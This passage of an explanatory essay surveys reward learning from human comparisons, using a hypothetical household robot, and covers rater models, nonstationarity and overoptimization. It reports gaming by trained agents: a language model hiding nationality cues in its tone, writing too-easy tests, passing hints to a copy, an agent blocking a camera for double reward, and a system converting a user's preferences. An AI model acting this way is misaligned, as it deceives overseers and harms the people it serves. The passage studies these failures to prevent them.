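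Guessing at random gives an average prediction loss of 0.69 on such answers. Partial return reduced the loss to 0.62, and regret reduced it to 0.57. Partial return typically gave a probability of 54% to the answer a person chose, and regret gave 57%. Ties lower both probabilities, but neither theory predicted individual answers very well.

In a more convincing analysis, the researchers looked at pairs of routes with the same difference in partial return, for which that theory predicts the same choice. People tended to prefer the route that had improved the van's position more. They were looking beyond the end of the clip, even in a simple game whose rewards they knew exactly.

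The choice of theory also affected what the van learned. With fewer than about 100 answers, the regret model produced near-perfect driving more often than the partial-return model. With several hundred, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, a van trained with that model drove worse than one that moved at random.

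Clips also don't show how likely each outcome was. Suppose a robot can try to carry a full basket downstairs in one trip, which is worth 11 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, and both are equally likely. Making two trips is worth 0. The single trip is the better choice because it is worth 0.5 on average, but if success were worth only 9, the average would be −0.5 and two trips would be better. A rater who compares clips by partial return and never makes mistakes would rank success first, two trips second and failure third in both cases, so more clips of the same kind would not show which choice is better. A rater who judged by regret would rank both outcomes of the single trip above two trips in the first case and below them in the second, but would need to know the odds.

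### When a step toward the goal earns the reward

If raters look ahead but the learning method assumes they don't, the learned reward includes some value, as it did in Atari. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three situations to show how bad the results can be.

In a household, the common situation could be an ordinary evening, the intermediate one a messy cooking lesson, and the goal a dish that the teenager makes alone. An ordinary evening has a reward of 0, and an attempt to move on to the lesson has a 1 in 100 chance of success per step. The lesson has a reward of −1. From there the robot can stay or move on to the goal, which has a reward of 20. After the goal, the household returns to ordinary evenings.

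The intended policy is always to move on. One round then takes an average of 100 steps in the common situation, one in the lesson and one at the goal, and earns 19. That is about 0.19 per step. For a goal reward of $M$ and a chance $\varepsilon$ of leaving the common situation, the general formula is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

Now suppose the reward model gives the lesson 1 instead of −1, because raters could see that it would be useful later. Everything else in the model is correct.

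| Policy | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the lesson | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward reaches its first lesson and never ends it. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result in this example. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the lesson would have the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of reward and value:

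$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V^*$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture, and $c$ and $k$ only change the scale and the zero point. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 6%. They prove in their first theorem that the agent will get stuck however small $\beta$ is, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

A second theorem shows how the standard method can produce the largest possible error. Suppose raters judge by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same situation. Both steps start with the same reward, so the choice depends only on the values of the situations that follow. The method treats this choice as evidence of a difference in reward. With unlimited answers that link all the situations, the learned reward becomes the value function plus a constant, so $\beta$ is 1. A third theorem shows that the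 agent then gets stuck in the lesson whenever the goal is worth more than about 1. Longer clips lead to a mixture of reward and value, which can still be enough to trap the agent.

Whether the reward model does harm depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the faulty reward of 1, staying in the lesson forever is worth 10 and moving on is worth about 20, so the agent moves on. An agent that looks further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99, values staying at 100 and moving on at about 41, so it stays in the lesson forever.

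Something similar happened to Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it walked left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues also describe a 1998 agent whose designers rewarded it for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal without ever arriving.

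All these agents could repeat a promising step as often as they liked, but success was rare or ended the rewards. Many of a family's wishes are like this. A teenager, for example, learns to cook only once. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. If it gets reward whenever a patient resists the urge for a minute, it may keep repeating that exercise, because a cured patient would stop coming.

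The theorems about getting stuck apply only to the three-situation example, and according to the paper, real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Developers would notice an agent stuck on a ladder and fix the problem, although the agent might then get stuck on a different step. The problem with the cooking lesson would be harder to notice because, in a two-second clip, the hundredth lesson looks as promising as the first.

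### Longer clips and rewards with memory

A longer clip shows more of the consequences. More reward accumulates inside it, and the rater's guess about the future matters less by comparison, so partial return becomes a better approximation. If a clip covered two months, the parents could see whether the teenager had learned to cook.

Longer clips take people more time to compare. Watching two 16-hour days of a robot's work would take 32 hours at normal speed, or half an hour at 64 times normal speed. The comparison would give the reward model a single answer about thousands of moments.

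In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests having an AI compare the recordings and briefly explain its choice, so that a person would only have to agree or disagree. Alternatively, two AIs could debate which recording is better, and a person could decide based on their arguments. Both would save a lot of time, but the person would be judging a summary, and anything it left out would be as hidden as something that happened off camera.

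Sometimes the missing information is in the past. A clip of the robot making dinner looks the same whether the teenager last cooked yesterday or two months ago. Suppose the parents' true reward for such a dinner is $2-0.2n$, where $n$ is the number of dinners the robot has made since the teenager last cooked. They are glad of the first few but would rather the robot stopped after ten. If $n$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 20, the average reward is 0. A reward model given only the clip can learn this average, but not that the reward becomes negative after ten dinners.

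Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could score a whole history. Van Roy describes the same need from the rater's side. A rater may keep a running impression $\tilde S$ of how things are going and update it by some rule $g$:

$$\tilde S_{t+1}=g(\tilde S_t,A_t,O_{t+1})$$

$A_t$ is the agent's action and $O_{t+1}$ is what the rater sees next. If the reward depends on this impression, the reward model has to learn both the rule and the reward from the same answers.

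The rater also needs to know the history. A caption such as "eighteenth dinner in a row" would easily provide it, and could make a two-second clip sufficient, but someone has to think to record that fact. If the parents haven't noticed that the teenager stopped cooking, they won't ask for the caption.

### Teaching the model or the rater

Engineers could also keep the short clips and interpret the answers more accurately. Marklund and Van Roy fit a reward function and a function for the rater's expectations together. In a simulation, two raters wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid and stay there. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two raters gave different answers, but the method learned the same reward from both because it treated the false belief as part of that rater's expectations.

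Under a regret model, if a rater with this false belief likes to see the robot head for the wrong wall, an agent that knows the real layout may wrongly conclude that there is something desirable there. The table shows when each model would learn a reward that matches the rater's wishes, given unlimited answers and an agent that knows how its environment works.

| How the rater chooses | Model assumes partial return | Model assumes regret | Model assumes bootstrapped return |
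|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions, but it requires a lot of data. In the simulation, on a grid with 25 squares, the method needed about 15,000 answers to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly three times as many answers as human raters gave for each Atari game in 2017.

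Learning became much slower when the researchers made the rater's expectations two, four or eight times as large. This is a serious problem for a lifelong learner, because the thirty years after a two-second clip are worth far more than anything in the clip. The parents' answers would mostly reflect their expectations and give very little information about the reward.

Comparing only clips that end in the same situation solves this problem in the simulation, because the expected future is then the same for both clips and cancels out. This would be hard in a house, where two clips rarely end in exactly the same situation. The difference between the endings may also be what the parents care about.

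*SP3O* (2026) assumes less foresight. It assumes that raters expect the agent to keep behaving as it does now, rather than perfectly, and they can get a sense of its current behavior by watching it. But the method trains the agent without a reward model, so engineers would have to adapt the method before it could provide a drive signal.

Another possibility is to train the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, returned to the delivery game and taught ten people to judge by partial return and another ten to judge by regret. Both groups' answers fitted the theory they had been taught more closely than did the answers of people without this training. The regret group's answers also led to better driving, while the partial-return group's answers led to comparatively poor driving.

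The researchers then taught people in the delivery game and had them judge a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. The partial-return training carried over, but the regret training did not. Participants in the regret group found it harder to stay focused, so tiredness may explain the failure. Changing only the wording of the question also helped in some cases. A family could probably learn to answer more usefully, but judging by regret is hard and requires some idea of what the best behavior would be.

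### Leaving the foresight to people

If raters will look ahead anyway, designers could rely on their foresight and limit how far ahead the agent looks, as Knox and Stone did with their Tetris program. This solves the problem of the endless cooking lesson. Suppose the reward model has learned pure value, so that reaching or staying in the lesson earns 18.6, reaching the goal earns 19.8, and an ordinary evening earns 0. An agent that adds up rewards over a long future stays in the lesson and collects 18.6 at every step. An agent that considers only the next reward moves on to the goal, because 19.8 is more than 18.6.

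Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind as a protection against reward hacking. Their agent chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still do things that pay off much later, but it learns to do them only if the overseer can see why they would.

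In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone instead of mentioning it. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model decided without using nationality and got a lower score.

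In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

A third experiment varied how far ahead the agent looked. The agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera so that they could push in two blocks and get twice the reward, but one-step agents did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, one-step agents became less reliable at the task. But even with very inaccurate estimates, an agent with a moderate horizon did the task well without blocking the camera. Designers may therefore be able to combine some planning by the agent with some foresight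 from people.

The protection depends on overseers judging an action before they know how it turned out. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the score of the result served as the approval. The agent learned to pass hints about nationality to the copy. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards, which depend on real consequences. Relying on experts' predictions keeps an agent from finding harmful strategies that nobody understands.

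MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected answers to the tests. An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that people can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move DeepMind's AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

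A brain-like agent would lose even more, because its critic mainly estimates distant rewards. The parents would have to supply that foresight themselves by approving of a messy lesson in October because it might lead to a dinner in March. If they overrated lessons, the robot would give too many, but it would have no reason to prolong one for approval it expected later.

### A test over months

The experiments on how raters choose used games and small grids, and the MONA experiments used two-step tasks and another grid. A test over months needs a goal that takes months to reach and that researchers can measure at the end. Language teaching would work, because an exam after six months measures fairly well whether learners got what they wanted from the course.

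Researchers could randomly assign several thousand learners to AI tutors that differ only in their reward. For some tutors, raters would compare ten-second clips of lessons, and researchers would fit a reward model assuming either partial return or bootstrapped return. For others, raters would compare summaries of a whole month. A third group of tutors would use MONA, with experienced teachers approving each exercise. Some learners would take an exam after a week, others after a month or six months. Every method would get the same number of hours from its raters, who would never see the exam results.

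If the clip-trained tutors did as well as the summary-trained ones even after six months, short clips would be good enough for goals of this kind. If only the partial-return tutors fell behind as the delay grew, the problem would be the theory of how raters choose, which engineers could replace. If both kinds of clip-trained tutor fell behind, the clips would probably be leaving out something the raters needed to know. If every AI tutor did worse than an ordinary course, the raters themselves might be unable to tell which lessons would help. The researchers should also check how often each tutor repeats exercises a learner has already mastered, since a tutor rewarded for visible progress could keep a learner on easy exercises for months.

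## Whether the reward model keeps its meaning as the agent and its world model change

A family's answers describe what it wanted from the robot at the time. Over thirty years, the robot will get into situations that no early clip showed, its world model will sort things into new categories, and the family will come to want different things, partly because of the robot's influence. Researchers call such changes nonstationarity. Experiments have covered new situations fairly well and changing wishes to some extent, but most work on changing categories is theoretical.

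### Situations the early answers didn't cover

In a 2017 test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

This probably happened because the agent's improvement changed the behavior that the reward model had to score. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so early clips show many lost points and few winning shots. A model fitted to those clips can learn to penalize misses without learning to reward winning shots, so it would not penalize an endless volley, which contains no misses. Similarly, if a household robot's first clips mostly show it dropping things, the reward model might give full reward to a robot that only ever carries one cup at a time.

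Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, but they also reduced the rate as training went on, to about half as many answers per step each time the number of steps doubled. On that schedule, a family that gave 500 answers in the robot's second year would give another 500 between the end of year 16 and the end of year 32, or about 31 a year. This suits an agent whose behavior settles down, but it would give too little feedback if the household changed late, for example by adopting a baby in year 20.

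When new answers change the reward model, the critic's estimates still reflect the old reward. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so the critic correctly values its situation at 100. New answers then raise the reward to 2, and the correct value becomes 200. The first prediction error is only 2 + 0.99 × 100 − 100, or 1. A critic that corrects a tenth of each error moves to 100.1 and takes nearly 700 steps to close half the gap. With a discount factor of 0.999, it takes nearly 7,000. While the critic adjusts, the robot compares plans using a mixture of old and new estimates. Relabeling stored experience with the new reward, as in PEBBLE, lets the critic make many of these corrections without waiting for new experience.

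A trained agent can also end up almost always taking the same action in a given situation, so it seldom tries the actions that a new reward would favor. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping choices varied, for the simulated robots. They changed no other setting of the learning algorithm.

Continual updates can also go wrong in language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy. Earlier methods of this kind worked for a while and then got much worse. A slight change to the policy's update rule prevented this collapse, so a changing reward is workable if the learning algorithm is designed for it.

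### When "person" becomes two categories

A robot's concepts can change even if nothing in the house does. With more experience, its world model might split "person" into "adult" and "child", because children move less predictably, or merge people and dogs into "living thing". The effect on the reward depends on what the reward model takes as input.

Changes in the world model can affect a reward model that uses the world model's internal features, as in the hybrid design with a trained social drive. They don't affect a reward model that works from camera images, as the Atari reward models worked from the screen.

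Suppose feature 212 is active when the robot's world model represents a person nearby, and the reward model has learned to give −10 for a collision while that feature is active. The feature then splits, so that 212 responds only to adults and a new feature, 873, responds to children. The reward model has not learned to give feature 873 any weight, so the robot receives no penalty for knocking over a toddler. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes raises a similar possibility for an AI with a fixed goal. If it replaced a confused old concept with new ones, it might begin with no feelings about the new ones and end up callous.

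Merging categories in the world model can do similar damage. Suppose the reward model gives a penalty of 2 for hitting a dog, and the world model then merges "dog" and "person" into "living thing". If the merged category takes over the old dog feature, the penalty for hitting a person may also be only 2.

Camera images avoid both failures but cause others.

| What happens | Reward model that uses camera images | Reward model that uses the world model's features |
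|---|---|---|
| "Person" splits into "adult" and "child" | The penalty stays the same | The penalty for hitting a child may disappear |
| People and dogs merge into "living thing" | The penalty stays the same | The penalty for hitting a person may shrink |
| A toddler hides under a blanket | Hitting the blanket may cost nothing, because nothing looks like a person | The penalty applies if the robot has worked out that the toddler is there |
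| The robot learns that faces on television aren't people | Bumping into the television may still bring a penalty | The penalty can disappear |

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a way to keep a features-based model up to date. It gives a language model's reward model access to the policy's internal activity and retrains a small part of the reward model in every training round. This could help with gradual drift, but a sudden split is harder to handle because at first no one has labeled any behavior that involves the new feature.

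### Carrying a goal into a new world model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its world model contains. A goal defined in terms of one ontology may no longer be well defined if the agent adopts another. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by how atoms move, and then learn quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

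The agent can avoid such a crisis if its goal refers only to its sensor readings, as a camera-based reward model's does. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, not the readings, and an agent might manipulate the readings.

De Blanc suggested translating the goal instead:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Here $U_{\text{old}}(s')$ is how desirable state $s'$ was in the old ontology, and $\phi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to it. A search program looks for translations in both directions that let each world model predict the other's behavior and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

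De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. When it discovers that there are five locations, the translation matches the old ends with the new ends, and the new middle location about equally with the two old inner ones. The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations, the translation would have given a value of 1 to the new fourth location and about 0.5 to the middle one. In this example, the translation preserves a goal that the agent can recognize with its sensors, but spreads some of the value of a goal it can't recognize to a neighboring location.

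De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large world models. But engineers could use a simpler version if they had saved the clips that the family compared. They could run those clips through the new world model and refit the reward model to the same answers. Any old clip of the robot bumping into a child would now activate feature 873, and the penalty would return. This works only if the saved clips include such a collision, and the family's answers don't cover questions that arose later.

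Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on this problem at the company Aligned AI, discusses those questions in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He uses "model splintering" for cases where the features behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal to the new situation. The cases range from a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car, to a new theory of physics. Sometimes an old concept has more than one successor, as when "hot" led both to the physicist's temperature and to the study of how warm things feel.

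In Armstrong's example, an AI gets reward for pictures of smiling people labeled "happy" and not for pictures of unsmiling people labeled "sad". It then gains the ability to change the labels, so it can label an unsmiling face "happy". The original examples don't determine whether the reward was for the smile or for the word. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the smile and the word no longer always appear together, and to generate several candidate rewards that people could choose between.

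A household robot's learned reward might become ambiguous when a grandmother starts visiting through a screen on wheels. Until then, every face and voice in the house came with a body, so the family's preferences could fit either a reward for protecting bodies or one for protecting anything that talks. The robot could ask the family which they meant before pushing the screen aside.

There could be far too many candidates, since even a picture of a zero has hundreds of curves that a program could treat as separate features. Armstrong answers that new, unlabeled experience shows which features can occur without each other, and only those need separate candidates. Armstrong knows of no theory showing that extrapolation must succeed or must fail, but gives a hopeful example from history, where the claim that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women.

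Byrnes is less hopeful. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes concepts such as helpfulness as bundles of associations that can conflict in unfamiliar cases. For example, it is unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would be helpful. Byrnes also thinks people overestimate how well such concepts extend to new cases, because they draw on their own social instincts whenever they apply one.

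The family's reactions can fill gaps in the concept, but only if the family sees the strange case in a clip and understands it. Without that feedback, some researchers expect the AI's mistakes to be disastrous, while others expect it to go off course gradually. Byrnes leans toward expecting disaster but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

### A network that has to learn for thirty years

A reward model that receives new answers throughout its life must also stay able to learn from them. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary networks gradually lose this ability.

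In one study, image-recognition networks learned a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, and some did worse. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%.

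A simulated ant that learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also lost its ability to learn. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the ant did worse and worse after the first change. When the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the units in its network had become inactive. A lifelong learner could therefore lose its ability to learn even in a house where nothing changes.

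Dohare and colleagues prevented most of the loss by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, also helped, but it kept the ant's weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behavior. Christiano and colleagues used L2 regularization to prevent overfitting in their reward models, so those models may have had some protection.

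The danger may also be smaller in a house than in these experiments. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks lost less plasticity when tasks changed gradually, as a family's habits usually do. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that raising a network's effective learning rate again can restore some of its early ability to learn useful features.

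A network can also learn new things easily and lose old ones. Pan and colleagues describe a standard measure of this forgetting:

$$F=\max(p_{\text{then}}-p_{\text{now}},\,0)$$

Forgetting on a task is $p_{\text{then}} - p_{\text{now}}$, where $p_{\text{then}}$ is performance just after learning the task and $p_{\text{now}}$ is performance on it after learning others. If a reward model correctly predicts 90% of the parents' choices about a baby in year three but only 60% in year twenty, its forgetting is 0.3. The family may not notice the decline until they are caring for a baby again, such as a visiting grandchild.

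*RL's Razor* (2025) found that language models and simulated robots forgot much more when trained to copy given answers than when trained by reinforcement learning. Reward models also learn from given answers, so they may be at greater risk of forgetting than the agents they train. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting with several reinforcement learning methods in models that process both images and text.

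*HPSv3++* (2026) addressed forgetting in a reward model that scores computer-generated images. When the researchers trained the model on images from newer generators, they removed the part of each update that would have interfered with its earlier judgments. The model learned to judge the new images and could still judge the old ones. This is good evidence that a reward model can take in one large batch of new material. A household robot's reward model would have to do this many times, and some of its old judgments ought to change.

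### When the family changes its mind

After a baby arrives, the parents may want less noise but still want clean floors. A reward model that discards all their old answers has to relearn that they want clean floors, but one that keeps them all will be slow to learn that they want less noise.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, forget selectively. Their program chooses between answers from 21 language models for each of 1,500 users, and sees a user's rating only for the answer it picks. For each direction in its feature space, it keeps track of how uncertain its predictions are. Ordinary methods only ever reduce this uncertainty as data come in. PEARL increases it again after an unusually large error:

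$$A^{-1}\leftarrow A^{-1}+\eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\,g\,g^{\top}$$

The matrix $A^{-1}$ stores the uncertainty, $g$ contains the features of the chosen answer, $r$ and $\hat r$ are the actual and predicted ratings, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. An error of 0.4 adds 16 times as much uncertainty as an error of 0.1, and only in the direction of $g$. The program then tries more options of that kind. The household robot would try quieter ways of working but would not experiment with leaving the floors dirty.

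In an experiment that changed some of the users' preferences, PEARL did 3 to 10 points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate. An outdated reward model can be worse than none, since a model that had stopped learning scored 0.480, while choosing at random scored 0.537.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) simulated requests in homes and offices, such as fetching someone's favorite drink. Language models played 40 users with unusual tastes, and the agents kept written notes on each user instead of training a reward model. The users' tastes then changed, and the agents had a chance to learn the new ones. The table shows how often the agents succeeded in a final test without feedback.

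| What the agent could use | Success after the change |
|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% |
| Memory and questions before acting | 35.7% |
| Memory and corrections after acting | 68.3% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 68.8% |

Agents that could only ask questions did worse than agents with no memory. Once they had a note that a user liked Coke, they saw no need to ask and kept bringing Coke, even when the note was wrong. The agent can find such an error only if someone complains after it acts.

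Sometimes people don't yet know what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that watches somebody learn from experience which choices are best. If the observer can assume only that the person's choices improve enough over time, it can learn to pick good actions, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better one option is than another. A robot that watches new parents might learn that they prefer a quiet evening to a clean kitchen, but not how dirty the kitchen can get before they change their minds.

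### When the robot changes the family's mind

In the experiments on changing preferences, the researchers decided how people's wishes would change. But a robot that lives with a family for decades will itself influence the family's wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the experience at −100. But seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each further one at +100.

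If the system gets its reward from Bob's opinion at each moment, it loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every step. With any planning horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert him. The reward model can be perfectly accurate about Bob's current wishes throughout, so tracking his preferences better wouldn't prevent this.

The system could instead keep the reward model it learned at the start. If it learned that model from the original Bob, it would leave him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he gave his answers, the system would keep him that way, even if he later began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will say he wants more of the same as long as the system keeps him convinced.

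A household robot might influence a family's preferences less dramatically. Parents who want their teenager to learn to cook may get used to the robot's dinners. If everyone's answers favor the robot's cooking after two years, the reward model correctly learns a preference that the robot helped create.

A shorter planning horizon prevents influence that raises reward only after a long time, but it can encourage other kinds. Clickbait, for example, gets attention immediately and erodes users' trust in a website only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should optimize when preferences change, and each either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One cautious definition lets the AI follow a plan only if every possible version of the person would like it at least as much as the AI doing nothing, and in Bob's case this rules out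 everything except doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

### What the usual remedies can fix

Continued labeling, relabeling and ensembles help with different kinds of change.

| Remedy | New situations | New concepts | New wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued labeling | Helps once raters have seen the situation | Helps if the change affects behavior in the clips | Helps, but also rewards wishes that the agent has caused |
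| Relabeling | Speeds up learning after new answers arrive | Works if the robot has kept its camera images | Speeds up learning after new answers arrive |
| Ensembles | Often flag unfamiliar cases | May miss a new feature | Don't detect the change |

Continued labeling helps the most, but it can also reinforce the reward model's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on the agent's latest output. The agent seeks out behavior that the reward model overrates, and this behavior then dominates the next round of training data. In small experiments, this feedback was particularly likely to reinforce errors when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Gauthier and colleagues prevented the problem in simulations and in a small language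 model by penalizing the agent according to how its output would shift the retrained reward model. A family could also reduce the problem by comparing some clips of behavior that the robot doesn't currently favor.

Relabeling only applies what the reward model has already learned to old memories. It also can't be done if the robot saved only its old world model's features to save space, because a reward model built on the new features can't score those memories.

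An ensemble can flag cases where evidence is scarce, but not cases where it is out of date. If the family used to like vacuuming at seven and no longer does, all three models will confidently predict the old preference, much like the agents that kept bringing Coke. The models may also give similar predictions when feature 873 is active. It was never active in the old clips, so L2 regularization will have pushed its weight toward zero in every model, and none of them will penalize the robot for knocking over the toddler.

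### Replacing the world model in the same house

Researchers have changed the agent's situation, its tasks and what its users want. To find out whether a reward model keeps its meaning after a major change in the agent's concepts, they would have to hold these constant and change only the world model.

They could begin with a robot in a simulated house where they know the true reward. A synthetic rater would compare clips until the robot behaved well, and would then stop answering. The researchers would replace the robot's world model with a larger one, trained on much more varied experience, and check that it really did divide people, animals and objects differently. They would then train new agents in the same house with four kinds of reward model:

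- one that uses camera images
- one that uses the new features with the old weights
- one that translates the new features into the old ones, as de Blanc suggested
- one refitted to the old answers after running the saved clips through the new world model

A reward model would pass if, without any new human answers, its agents earned about as much true reward as the original robot and caused rare but serious accidents, such as knocking over a child, no more often than it did. Average reward alone could hide a missing penalty for something that seldom happens.

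The researchers should then add cases that the old answers don't settle, such as the grandmother on the wheeled screen. In these cases, a good reward model's output should show that several readings fit the answers, and a confident score should count as a failure even if it happens to be right. The researchers should also replace the world model several times in a row and retest the earliest judgments after each replacement, because small translation errors could add up over thirty years.

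## What a lifetime of optimization does to an imperfect reward model

A reward model can be wrong even if the house, the robot's concepts and the family's wishes all stay the same. People can label only some kinds of behavior, so the model has to estimate the reward for the rest, and some of its estimates are too high. An agent that keeps looking for more reward will tend to find the behaviors whose reward is overestimated. Researchers call it overoptimization when the agent's true performance falls while its measured reward rises.

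### Atari agents on a frozen reward model

To test what happens when a reward model stops receiving new labels, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept learning, even though a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than a changing one. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

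In those three games, once the agent found behavior that the reward model overrated, the predicted reward rose dramatically and the true score collapsed. An engineer who could see only the predicted reward would have thought training was going very well.

Each frozen model had already trained one agent successfully, so it had no obvious defect. But the labels it learned from mostly covered behavior that agent had tried. The new agents probably explored differently and reached behavior that nobody had compared.

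Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When labeling continued during training, the predicted reward sometimes rose while the score dropped, especially if the labels contained mistakes. These drops were temporary, because raters could mark an exploit as bad once it appeared often enough in the clips.

### A curve that rises and then falls

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true reward throughout training, and collecting human judgments that often is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimized the language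 model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured how far training had moved the language model's policy $\pi$ from its starting policy $\pi_0$ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in twenty, the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

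$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The score starts at zero, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0,\qquad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

The curve returns to zero at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Beyond that point, the agent is worse than it was before training, and the formula has no lower limit.

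The table uses $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, chosen for illustration.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 30 | 900 | −10.8 |

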